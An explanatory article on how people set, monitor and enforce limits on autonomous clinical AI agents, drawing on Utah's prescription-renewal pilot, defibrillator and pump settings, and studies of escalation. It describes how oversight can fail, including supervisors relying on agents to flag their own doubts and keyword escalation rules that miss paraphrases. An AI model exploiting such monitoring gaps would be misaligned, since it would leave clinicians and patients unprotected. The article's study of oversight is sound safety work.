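# Human oversight of autonomous clinical agents: how safety parameters are set, monitored and enforced over time

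## What is an autonomous clinical agent, and what does overseeing one involve?

An autonomous clinical agent is an AI system that carries out clinical actions, often in several steps, without a clinician approving each one beforehand. Overseeing it means deciding what it may do, checking that it stays safe, and restricting or stopping it if it doesn't. Some medical devices, such as insulin pumps, have adjusted treatment automatically within narrow limits for years. Software that makes decisions that used to require a doctor's signature is newer. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions.

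### One refill by two routes

When a patient's blood-pressure tablets are about to run out, the patient ordinarily messages the clinic, and the request joins a queue. A clinician, often one covering for the patient's own doctor, opens the request, decides whether to approve it and, if so, signs the prescription. It then goes electronically to a pharmacist, who dispenses the drug. The signature authorises one drug for one person on one occasion. Having to sign also gives the clinician a reason to open the patient's chart, which may hold a blood test showing weaker kidneys or a discharge letter stopping the drug. How often clinicians open the chart is uncertain. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the pilot, reports in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that covering clinicians frequently approve such requests with limited review of the patient's recent tests, but it admits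 that precise national data are scarce.

Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for patients in Utah without a queue. According to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), the patient confirms being in Utah, enters the drug, picks an in-state pharmacy, uploads an identity document and a selfie, and pays $4. The system verifies the earlier prescription, asks some health questions and checks a dispensing record from Surescripts, a network that shows which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If nothing breaks its rules, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, the lengths given in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Otherwise the agent escalates, meaning it hands the case to a clinician instead of acting. Pharmacists must now also recognise prescriptions that software has issued, as the trade magazine Drug Topics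 (2026) pointed out.

On this second route, once the pilot's early stages are over, no clinician considers the patient before the prescription goes out. People instead exercise their judgement months earlier, when they choose the drugs and write the questions, and afterwards, when they review what the system has done. The system also has less information to work from, since a dispensing record shows that the patient collected the tablets but not their blood pressure, kidney function or what a hospital doctor advised last week.

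The change is smaller than it looks in one respect, because Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or for the quantity last dispensed. The Office cites this as a precedent but says the comparison is limited. A pharmacist talks to the customer and may remember them, and the pilot covers only long-term illness, where missing test results matter most.

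### Advice and action

Most clinical AI only advises. Decision support software flags a drug interaction or suggests a diagnosis, and a person decides whether to act on it. Xu, Ko and Kvedar explain in *AI agents in clinical practice* (2026) that an agent goes further and turns information into action by operating other software, for instance by calling clinics and checking the user's calendar for a free slot. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* treats drafting an order for a clinician to approve and placing an order as different degrees of agency. They remain different even if the same model wrote both orders.

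A buyer cannot tell from the word "agentic" which side of that line a product falls on. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, implementers and clinical users in the United States and found no shared definition of the term. Developers meant software that plans, breaks a problem into parts, remembers and uses tools. Clinicians and implementers meant the more limited automation of a workflow with concrete steps. One professor of medicine called the term a buzzword and complained that people assume future agents will do whatever current models cannot.

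Neither meaning specifies who authorises the action. An agent that makes elaborate plans may still need a signature on every order, while the controller in an insulin pump may plan very little but change the dose all night without approval for each change. Ardic (2026), a review of clinical agents, treats human oversight as a deployment safeguard rather than a capability of the agent. Two hospitals could therefore buy the same agent and run it with very different amounts of autonomy.

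### Five levels and two boundaries

In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint article published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research (JMIR) in November 2026, Liu and Liu propose a five-level scale based on authorisation. For the blood-pressure refill, the levels are roughly as follows.

| Level | Name | What the system does with the refill |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Displays past prescriptions and test results |
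| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends renewal; the clinician writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the finished prescription and sends it once a clinician approves it for this patient |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Sends renewals of listed drugs by itself, within fixed rules |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages the blood pressure over months, changing drug or dose as readings come in |

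At A2, unlike A1, the system prepares actions that a computer can execute. The order exists before the clinician has thought about it, and a click may be enough to release it. Liu and Liu therefore require authorisation that is explicit, informed and specific to the case. Without those conditions, a clinician could sign an order without thinking it through.

A2 requires a signature for each case, but at A3 the system acts without anyone authorising the specific case at the time. A protocol that a physician approved earlier does not count as that authorisation, because it covers a class of patients rather than the individual patient. Utah officials drew a similar line in a draft law of 24 November 2026. According to a blog post, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft separates "assistive" systems, which take no clinical action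 without a licensed provider's decision, from "directive" ones, which act under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews the result.

A level applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, so a single product can have several levels. Doctronic also runs a chatbot that discusses symptoms and suggests diagnoses, which is advice. The level of its renewals can change while the software stays the same. In the pilot's first phase, a physician must review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, which fits A2. When the physician reviews renewals only afterwards, the same model handling the same request is at A3. Liu and Liu do not think every system should move up the scale, and they think A1 or A2 may remain appropriate. They would make any grant of authority depend on a written scope of practice and a safety case. Nobody has yet shown that two assessors would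 place the same system at the same level, and Liu and Liu call for independent tests of this.

### Safety parameters, and who looks after them

At A3, rules do the work that the signature did at A2. A safety parameter is a value or rule, set by people, that bounds what an agent may do or says when it must stop or ask. Utah's pilot supplies good examples:

- A drug list: about 190 maintenance medicines, excluding controlled substances, injectables, short antibiotic courses and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.
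- An escalation threshold: under changes that the Office proposed in May 2026, a patient renewing the anticoagulant apixaban would first answer questions about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and invasive procedures, and a single yes would send the request to a physician.
- A data requirement: for the diuretic chlorthalidone, the same proposal asks for a basic metabolic panel, a blood test covering salts and kidney function, on file within 30 days of the first refill.
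- A review rate: physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the design.

Somebody has to set these values, somebody has to monitor whether the agent stays safe under them, and somebody has to enforce them.

The developer, who knows the system best and also has the most to gain from loose limits, usually sets the first safety parameters. Doctronic wrote the safety protocol for the pilot. Utah-licensed physicians and pharmacists, working with the state's licensing division, then recommended removing several riskier drugs, and those drugs came off the list before launch. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the Office's director to approve amendments to the protocol in writing.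 Patients deal with the company directly, so no hospital is involved. When an agent works inside a hospital, the hospital also sets which records the agent can read, which ordering functions it can use, and which clinician receives its escalations.

Monitoring again falls first on the developer. The agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for it and requires a monthly report to the state. The report gives the numbers of accepted and denied renewals, how many of each a physician reviewed, how often physician and AI agreed, complaints, and excerpts from a random sample of cases. Supervising clinicians review cases to produce the figures on how often physician and AI agreed. Because the regulator relies on these reports, it depends heavily on what the company has noticed. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but it may never learn of a patient who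 faints at home and goes to an unconnected emergency department. A hospital is better placed to notice such outcomes, because it can compare an agent's orders with what later happened to the same patients in its own wards.

Enforcement can apply to a single case or to the whole system. In a single case, the developer's software blocks any drug that is not on the list, and a supervising clinician decides any request the agent escalates. At the system level, a hospital can withdraw the agent's access to its records. Utah's Office can demand a plan to fix a failing, nullify the agreement if the plan is inadequate, or end the arrangement at any time and for any reason. Monitoring can also lead people to change the settings. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly questioned several drugs on the list, the Office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and,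 for the same reasons, the rest of its class.

### When a person looks

Oversight arrangements differ mainly in timing. Under prior approval, which engineers call "human in the loop", a clinician authorises each action before it takes effect. This can stop an error before it reaches the patient, but it requires a clinician's attention on every case, even though most may not need it. Under supervisory monitoring, or "human on the loop", the agent acts alone while people watch its performance and can intervene. Under retrospective review, a clinician examines all or a sample of the agent's actions after they have taken effect.

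Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, argue that a supervisor "on the loop" is in a weaker position than the phrase suggests. They compare the supervisor to a school principal who learns of trouble only when a pupil appears at the office. The supervisor relies on the agent to recognise unusual cases and escalate them, and they judge AI to be much worse at knowing when to ask for help than at passing medical examinations. Theirs is an opinion article with no new measurements, but the same reliance exists with any system that decides for itself when to escalate. Supervisors therefore need information that does not depend on the agent's own doubts, such as a retrospective review of a random sample of cases, which can find errors the agent made with full confidence.

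Retrospective review cannot undo an action that has already been taken. A physician who finds a mistaken prescription renewal after two days can telephone the patient, who still has most of the tablets, but if the mistake was an intravenous dose, the physician can only learn from it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* therefore places human oversight before high-consequence or irreversible actions.

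Prior approval also has a weakness, because reviewers can rely too much on the system. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it has usually been right. For example, a physician who has approved 300 sound renewals may stop opening the chart before approving the next one. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of examining the evidence oneself. A physician might renew a drug despite an abnormal kidney test on the screen because the system marked the request as safe.

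### How much autonomy is in use at the end of 2026

Few systems act at A3, and those that do work in narrow settings. Nearly all of the people Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed said that current systems need continuing human oversight, and one rated them "0% autonomous". Another described software for programming deep brain stimulators that had cut the clinician's time from fifteen minutes per patient to five, though the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect. Interviewees attributed this restraint to liability as well as error, since the clinician is accountable for the outcome either way. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues concluded that fully autonomous systems do not exist in clinical settings.

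That conclusion is based on interviews held from August to December 2025, before Utah's pilot began in January 2026. State officials had waived the requirements that keep AI from prescribing, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The interview sample also leans towards researchers, students and executives, and its list of participants labels only a nurse practitioner and a medical student as clinical end users. Still, the general picture barely changes with one pilot in which the AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests by September.

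Later publications report much the same. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, found no current system that runs a clinical workflow from end to end with minimal oversight, and *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* describes present deployments as substantially human-supervised. In Germany, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 physicians and nurses for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. The interviewees mostly described what they expected from agents, which was less routine paperwork and more time spent monitoring and verifying.

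Much of what vendors and laboratories call a clinical agent is still only a demonstration or an announcement. Xu and colleagues catalogued 29 agents and graded the evidence for each. Twenty had no peer-reviewed evaluation. The other nine had reached only the early testing tier, which includes simulations, benchmark data and vendors' observational claims, and none had a prospective study of its clinical impact. Ardic, writing in November, likewise found mostly technical validation and proof-of-concept work. Agents are mostly used in administration, where they can already have considerable autonomy. Cohere Health, whose software processes requests for insurers to approve treatment in advance, reports that it handles more than 12 million requests a year and approves 90% of submissions automatically. Xu and colleagues want such figures to be independently audited.

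Most research on AI that treats patients without case-by-case review concerns devices that control a single bodily variable. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to classify 8,532 AI trials registered up to April 2026, so the counts are approximate. In 184 of them, about 2%, the AI could change treatment without mandatory human review of each decision. About 68% of these concerned closed-loop glucose control, in which a controller adjusts insulin from sensor readings. The rest covered anaesthesia, breathing support, drugs that raise blood pressure, and nerve stimulation. One of the more ambitious trials tests an algorithm that adjusts sedation throughout a surgical abortion with no anaesthesiologist involved in the decision. In the control group, experienced anaesthesiologists set the doses by hand.

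## What do implanted defibrillators and drug pumps show about setting safety parameters?

Supervised automatic treatment is older than these trials. For decades, doctors have implanted defibrillators that shock the heart without a person approving each shock. Hospitals later bought drug pumps with software that checks the dose, and people with diabetes now wear pumps that adjust their insulin dose. People chose the settings for all these machines, and sometimes learned years later that the settings were poor.

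### A heart rate and a delay

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator, or ICD, usually sits under the skin of the chest, with a wire called a lead running to the heart. It treats two fast rhythms of the lower chambers. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers and pumps almost no blood, and the patient dies within minutes without treatment. Ventricular tachycardia can turn into fibrillation, but it can also stop by itself after a few seconds. The device measures the time between heartbeats and cannot detect whether the patient has collapsed or is climbing stairs. According to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, the first step towards treatment is a heart rate above a programmed value for a programmed time.

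Clinicians usually set several such pairs of numbers, one for each range of heart rates. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* (Martini, Kalscheur and colleagues, 2022) gives the settings one American clinic adopted. A Boston Scientific device there records but does not treat a rhythm above 150 beats per minute that lasts 20 seconds. Above 195, it waits 12 seconds before trying antitachycardia pacing, a burst of rapid, low-energy pulses that can interrupt the arrhythmia, and gives a shock if that fails. Above 220, it waits 7 seconds, then charges for a shock at maximum output. Some other makers' devices count heartbeats instead of seconds. At 200 beats per minute, a rule requiring 30 fast beats out of 40 takes at least nine seconds to satisfy.

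A low threshold and a short delay bring treatment sooner to a patient who is dying. They also lead the device to treat people who don't need it, because exercise, a fast rhythm from the heart's upper chambers or electrical noise from a damaged lead can look like a dangerous arrhythmia. An unnecessary shock is painful and may injure the heart muscle. Martini and colleagues explain that doctors accepted this risk for years because they believed that only rapid treatment would prevent sudden death.

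### What MADIT-RIT changed

The Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy (MADIT-RIT) tested that belief in 1,500 patients who were at high risk but had not yet had a dangerous ventricular arrhythmia. Moss and colleagues (2012) gave three groups of patients devices from the same maker with different settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. Therapy here means pacing or a shock, and it is inappropriate if the rhythm was not a ventricular arrhythmia.

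| Group | When the device treats | Patients with inappropriate therapy | Deaths from any cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 170–199 beats per minute after 2.5 seconds; 200 or more after 1 second | 20% | 6.6% |
| High-rate | 200 or more after 2.5 seconds; slower rhythms only recorded | 4% | 3.2% |
| Delayed | 170–199 after 60 seconds; 200–249 after 12 seconds; 250 or more after 2.5 seconds | 5% | 4.3% |

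No group had better hardware or a new drug, so the differences came from a few programmed settings. The evidence on unnecessary treatment is strong. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) describes two other studies with similar results. In PREPARE, 9% of patients with less aggressive programming received shocks in the first year, compared with 17% of other patients. In the randomised trial ADVANCE III, a longer detection time reduced treatments by 37%.

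The evidence on deaths is weaker. Only 71 patients died across all three groups, and the reduction in the delayed group could have been due to chance. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) described the results as hypothesis-generating and suggested that pacing might do harm, whereas earlier research had mostly blamed the shocks. *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, by Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, later acknowledged that researchers still did not fully understand why fewer patients died.

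Many arrhythmias end without treatment, which makes waiting safer than it sounds. Wearable defibrillators, which let a conscious patient cancel a shock by pressing a button, provide some direct evidence. De Sensi and colleagues describe a European registry in which 22 patients cancelled 47 impending treatments. Twenty-four of the 47 episodes were sustained ventricular tachycardia, which the older ICD settings might have treated at once.

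A longer wait still means the device will miss some patients who need it. Stuart, in *AHA*, quotes an editorial in which the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff recommended waiting for certainty and accepted "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias" in exchange for better survival overall. Whoever programs the threshold must therefore trade off two kinds of error, because no setting removes both.

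### Getting new settings into old devices

The manufacturer ships each ICD with default settings, which the implanting physician can change. Professional societies publish recommended values, but a patient's device may still not follow the evidence. Martini and colleagues cite a registry of ICDs implanted before MADIT-RIT was published. Within 20 months of publication, clinicians had reprogrammed 64% of them, but only 2% to the high-rate or delayed settings. Saleh, Arnold and colleagues, in *Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming*, found that 68.7% of 1,815 European devices implanted between 2018 and 2022 did not follow the recommendations.

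Changing the default settings had more effect. Perrotta, Calò and colleagues, in *Adherence to consensus-based implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming and impact on therapy delivery*, studied 4,021 Italian patients on Boston Scientific's monitoring network. Before 2020, 8 of 2,286 devices met every criterion for high-rate programming. The company changed its defaults in June 2020, and by 2023 the share had reached 15%. The share meeting one criterion, recording without treating in the lowest zone, rose from 18% to 88%. Two of the researchers work for the company, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Still, device settings followed the new defaults closely, and clinicians rarely revisited them after the initial programming. Over the whole study, the share of devices meeting every criterion rose only from 4% at the first check to 5% at the last.

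A clinic can also make reprogramming routine. Martini and colleagues applied one protocol to all 193 eligible patients, including those with older devices. None had inappropriate therapy afterward, compared with 2.4% of an earlier group. The study was small and nearly all the patients were men, but it shows that a clinic can reprogram every eligible patient's device if it doesn't wait for an inappropriate shock first.

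Remote monitoring can prompt clinicians to review an ICD's settings. The device sends data from the patient's home and raises an alert when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Watanabe, Nishii and colleagues (2026) report in *Expert Consensus Statement* that daily transmission cut the median time from an arrhythmia to a medical response from 35.5 days to one day in one randomised trial. In another, 5.0% of monitored patients had an inappropriate shock within 27 months, compared with 10.4% of patients with ordinary follow-up. If the data show bouts of atrial fibrillation, a fast and irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers, the clinic can change the settings before the device mistakes one for a more dangerous rhythm.

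That last step still usually requires a visit. *Clinical experience with remote programming of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Prasad, Tietz and colleagues, 2026) describes a service from the manufacturer Biotronik that lets an expert reprogram an ICD remotely, but the patient must go to a clinic that has the company's programming console. A company representative, not the local clinician, controlled 93% of the sessions. The manufacturer is therefore involved in both the first settings and many of the later ones.

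### When the recommended value was wrong

Some patients died with defibrillators set as the experts advised. *Failure to treat life threatening ventricular tachyarrhythmias*, published in 2017, reviewed ten patients whose ICDs worked normally but did not treat ventricular fibrillation in time. Five of them died of it. The societies had recommended a threshold of 185 to 200 beats per minute for all manufacturers' devices, although this was higher than the rate tested in trials for some of them. The paper found that the devices did not deliver the shock because the high threshold interacted with features particular to each manufacturer, such as the rules for deciding that an episode has ended.

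Specialists revised the recommendations for each manufacturer in response, but their *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues, 2020) still holds that randomised trials and large registries should count for more than individual cases. It points out that a patient who avoids an unnecessary shock never learns of it, whereas doctors document a missed arrhythmia in detail. Overseers who adjusted thresholds only in response to reported failures would probably drift back towards the settings that MADIT-RIT discredited.

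A setting can also become wrong for an individual patient when their treatment changes. Koya, Temma and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Statement-Concordant Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Programming on Therapy Reduction*, describe an implanted defibrillator that failed to treat a tachycardia because the rhythm was slower than the device's threshold. The patient had started an antiarrhythmic drug, which can slow such rhythms.

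### Infusion pumps and the warnings nurses dismiss

A nurse enters the dose on a hospital infusion pump, and software compares it with a drug library, the hospital's list of drugs with standard concentrations and dose limits. If the dose breaks a hard limit, the nurse cannot override the alert and must change the dose or stop using the library for that infusion. If it breaks a soft limit, the pump gives a warning that the nurse can dismiss. Some pumps also warn when a nurse changes the rate of a running infusion by more than a set percentage.

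Clinical staff override nearly all the infusion pump alerts they can. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions from 2014 to 2020. The pumps raised about 33 alerts for every 100 infusions that used the drug library. Staff overrode 96.4% of the alerts that could be overridden and changed the infusion in response to the rest.

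The data include neither the drugs nor the reasons, so they don't prove that 96% of the warnings were wrong. Many probably concerned deliberate changes, since nurses often raise a dose in steps until the patient responds, and warnings about rate changes were the most common kind. But a warning that looks the same for a routine step and a tenfold error does little to help the nurse tell them apart, and frequent false alarms can make people less attentive to real ones.

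Hard limits did better, though less clearly than the figures suggest. They produced 2.5 alerts per 100 infusions but 68% of the "good catches", which Souza and colleagues define as alerts that led to reprogramming. However, the researchers counted every hard-limit alert as a good catch, whether or not the dose would have harmed the patient. They all work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

A neonatal study gives a better idea of what hard limits stop because it checked individual cases. In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, staff overrode 8,075 of 10,168 warnings (79%) about doses above the soft maximum. The hard maximum blocked 160 attempts. The researchers examined 20 of these and judged 15 to be real discrepancies; the other five may have been attempts by nurses to fill the tubing quickly. Some of the entered doses were many times the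 maximum, in one case 29 times.

Hospitals shouldn't necessarily turn every soft limit into a hard one, because nurses can run the pump without the library, which removes the protection altogether. They did this for 4% of the infusions that Souza and colleagues studied. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* describes departments that bypassed the library 34% of the time. Some of the limits had been too strict, and the hospital loosened them to reduce the warnings and the bypassing.

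Hospitals can test a drug pump's dose limits before nurses use them. In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, researchers turned a neonatal unit's reports of past errors into test cases and checked whether the proposed limits would have caught those errors. Removing warnings needs a similar check. In *Sane Approach to Optimizing the Workload in Remote Monitoring*, Sane, Jäntti and colleagues (2025) switched off heart-device alerts that they considered clinically irrelevant, and also reviewed the alerts and setting changes of patients who later died. Manufacturers sometimes restrict which alerts clinics can turn off. According to Watanabe and colleagues, Biotronik's website does not let clinics turn off certain alerts about serious conditions.

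### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

Automated insulin delivery comes closest to an agent because it keeps adjusting the dose on its own, using readings from a glucose sensor under the skin. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first such system in 2016, according to *Full closed loop open‐source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes*. These systems are called hybrid because the patient still has to enter meals into the pump.

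The widely used Control-IQ algorithm forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead. According to *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, it reduces the background flow of insulin if the forecast falls below 112.5 mg/dL, stops it below 70, and increases it above 160. Above 180 it can also add a correction dose, but only 60% of the calculated amount and at most once an hour, which limits the harm a single bad forecast can do.

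People control some of the other settings and software controls the rest, but the split varies by product. The table is based on *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* and, for the CamAPS FX system, *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*.

| Setting | Who or what controls it |
|---|---|
| Insulin given per gram of carbohydrate | Patient and clinician; the algorithm does not set it |
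| Glucose target | Fixed in some systems; in CamAPS FX the user can choose from about 80 to 200 mg/dL |
| How long a dose is assumed to keep working | The user in some systems; in CamAPS FX the algorithm makes its own estimate |
| Background insulin rate | Patient and clinician program it; the algorithm adjusts delivery while it is running |

Users of CamAPS FX may think they have made the system more cautious when they have not. They can enter a duration of insulin action between two and eight hours, which affects the amount of active insulin shown on the screen, but the algorithm does not use it to decide how much insulin to deliver. Users who want less insulin for a while can turn on a separate mode, "Ease off", which raises the target and reduces delivery.

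Sensors fail or lose their connection, so designers must also choose a safe state, the condition a system enters when it is stopped or loses authority. When Control-IQ has had no sensor data for 20 minutes, it stops adjusting insulin doses and the pump goes back to the rates programmed for that patient. Automatic control resumes when the signal returns. Switching the pump off would be a poor choice because a person with type 1 diabetes becomes dangerously ill without insulin, and continuing to adjust the dose without current readings would also be dangerous.

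The fallback works well only if those programmed rates still suit the patient. The patient's weight or activity may change over months when the rates aren't needed, and an outdated rate may do no visible harm until the sensor fails. The patient also has to know when the automation has stopped, so *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* calls for an unmistakable display of whether automatic control is working. It also calls for a way to stop automatic control safely for at least 15 minutes.

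Some patients want more control than manufacturers allow. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* describes unregulated systems that people with diabetes have built from open-source software, partly to choose their own glucose targets. Like nurses who bypass the drug library, these patients are working outside limits that others set.

### Where the comparison with clinical agents fails

*Beyond Terminator Narratives* (Modi, 2026) proposes ICDs as a model for governing clinical agents. Modi argues that doctors came to trust the devices, without any guarantee that they would recognise every arrhythmia, because they had programmable limits, graded treatments, a way for clinicians to override them and records that anyone responsible could inspect. Modi recommends that agents have an equally clear scope and be monitored for drift, a change over time that alters their performance. The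 article is a short opinion piece that presents the ICD as a success and doesn't mention how long doctors used settings that gave patients needless shocks. That history strengthens the case for monitoring, but the devices differ from agents built on language models, AI systems trained to read and write text.

An ICD receives a few electrical signals, and engineers can test a precise condition such as 200 beats per minute on recorded rhythms. A language model has to interpret whatever a patient types or a colleague has written in the chart. A rule may require the agent to escalate if a patient taking apixaban reports bleeding, but the patient may write that their toothbrush has been pink since Tuesday. The rule helps only if the model recognises this as bleeding. Fixed yes-or-no questions, like those proposed in Utah, avoid part of this problem but miss anything they don't cover.

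The devices also have few ways to act. An ICD can record, pace or shock, and Control-IQ can give more or less of one drug, so a few numeric limits can cap the harm. An agent with access to a hospital's software might order a test, message the patient, change a prescription and cancel an appointment. These actions could be harmful in combination even if each is within its own limit. The comparison works best for agents with a narrow task. Utah's drug list resembles a hard limit in a drug library, and ordinary software can enforce it whatever the model outputs.

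Finally, an ICD set to 200 beats per minute keeps that threshold until somebody reprograms it. Some insulin algorithms learn from the patient, but they still control only one drug. A developer can replace the language model inside an agent without changing any written rule, and the new model may interpret the same answer differently. In the ICD deaths of 2015 to 2017, a threshold that worked in one maker's device failed in another's, where the surrounding software was different. An escalation rule tested with one model therefore needs testing again with the next.

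## How are an agent's safety parameters chosen?

Before an agent can start renewing prescriptions, the hospital has to write several kinds of rules. It makes sense to begin with the broadest, because an early decision can make a later one unnecessary. The hospital first decides which tasks and patients the agent may handle, then which drugs or orders, the numerical limits, the data that must be on file, the conditions for escalating a case, and finally what share of cases a person reviews. For example, if the anticoagulant apixaban is not on the drug list, the hospital does not have to write questions about bleeding.

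### From tasks to escalation triggers

An agent may be allowed to work on a task without being allowed to take every action within it. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) gives the example of an agent that monitors patients after surgery. It may fetch laboratory results and assess trends by itself, but it must consult a clinician before changing a dose or ordering a scan. Dinc and Ardic note that such boundaries also depend on what the institution can manage. A hospital without a night pharmacist may have nobody to receive an escalation at 3 a.m.

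A survey of US prescribers suggests that a hospital should set an agent's limits by patient as well as by drug, although it measured opinion rather than safety. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) asked 136 prescribers whether they would support AI that prescribes without a clinician's sign-off. For refills of low-risk drugs, 23.5% supported it for patients without complex illness and 14% for patients with it. For new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs, support was 5% or less.

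A list of permitted drugs, like the one in Utah, is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it excludes any drug that nobody has considered. Some entries also need to name the condition being treated. Propranolol, for instance, treats both migraine and irregular heart rhythms, and a hospital might let the agent renew it only for migraine.

Numerical limits should cover cumulative totals as well as single actions. A hospital can cap the dose, the length of supply and the change from the last prescription, but twelve harmless 30-day renewals still add up to a year without an examination, so it can also cap the number of renewals since a clinician last saw the patient. A soft limit on an agent has to send the case to a clinician, because the limit would do nothing if the agent could dismiss the warning itself, as a nurse can on an infusion pump.

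The hospital also decides which data must be present and how old they may be. Empty fields are a common source of error, since a blank under "allergies" may mean that the patient has none or that nobody asked. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for health agents that talk to patients, gives its top score only to agents that treat empty fields as possibly incomplete and ask about them. A hospital can require this by treating a blank as unknown and holding the renewal until someone fills in the field.

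*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) argues that asking the patient for a missing fact should be measured separately from escalating. It notes that needless escalation can delay care and add to clinicians' work. But an agent can also keep asking questions when it should hand over the case. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, tested five small language models on invented episodes in which the model had to answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate. When an episode required escalation, one model asked for clarification 70% of the time and escalated only 10% of the time. A hospital could limit the number of questions an agent may ask before it must escalate.

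The same tests suggest which triggers to write. The strongest model chose an acceptable action in 97% of episodes with complete and consistent information, and in 94% of those with an outdated summary. Its score fell to 78% when sources contradicted each other and to 69% when a decisive fact was missing. Zheng and colleagues then added simple rules that searched the text for contradictions, gaps and warning signs. Across the five models, the share of missed escalations fell from 32–97% to 12–24%. But the rules depended on exact wording, the same problem as in the pink toothbrush case. When the researchers paraphrased the trigger phrases, the rules recognised none of the new versions, and this failure does not depend on the model. The percentages are weak evidence about the best current agents, because the models were small and a single author chose the correct actions without clinicians checking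 them.

### Severity and reversibility

How strict these rules should be depends on how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo it. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Usually reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor harm** | Booking a follow-up visit for the wrong week | Taking blood for an unnecessary test |
| **Serious harm** | Renewing apixaban for a patient who has begun to bleed | Infusing too much of a chemotherapy drug |

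An agent can book visits by itself, with occasional checks. It might also order routine blood tests, with a cap on how many, because the small harm of an unnecessary blood draw adds up over hundreds of them. Chemotherapy should stay with clinicians. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) lists chemotherapy dosing, final diagnosis and withholding urgent care among the tasks that an AI system should never carry out.

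The apixaban renewal is the hardest to place, because a clinician can reverse it only after finding out about it. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) calls the relevant requirement recoverability. People must be able to detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or treat its effects, and the possible damage must have a limit. A system that doesn't meet these conditions should not get the authority, however competent it has proved to be. The article concerns machines that move or operate on patients, but the argument also holds for prescriptions. If a patient bleeds at home and tells no one, the failure goes undetected. A hospital might therefore delegate apixaban renewals only if someone contacts each patient within a few days.

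Escalation can itself cause harm if the patient needs treatment before a clinician is free. When Pan and colleagues decide how much checking a task needs, they consider time pressure, irreversibility, uncertainty and the risk of bias against particular groups of patients. A physician who sees one case at a time can rarely detect such bias, so Pan and colleagues want the hospital to identify the groups at risk in advance from its own test results.

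### When does a review pay?

Clinicians can't review everything, so a hospital needs a rule for which cases are worth their time. This is an old problem. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) credits Chow's "reject option" with formalising the trade-off between making errors and declining to answer.

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's action is wrong and *H* the cost of the harm if it is. *R* is the cost of a review, including the clinician's time and the delay to the patient. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of the agent's errors that a reviewer notices and corrects. Without a review, the expected cost of the action is *pH*. With one, the hospital pays *R* and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is *R* + *p*(1 − *c*)*H*. Review pays when

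*R* + *p*(1 − *c*)*H* < *pH*, which simplifies to *p* > *R*/(*cH*).

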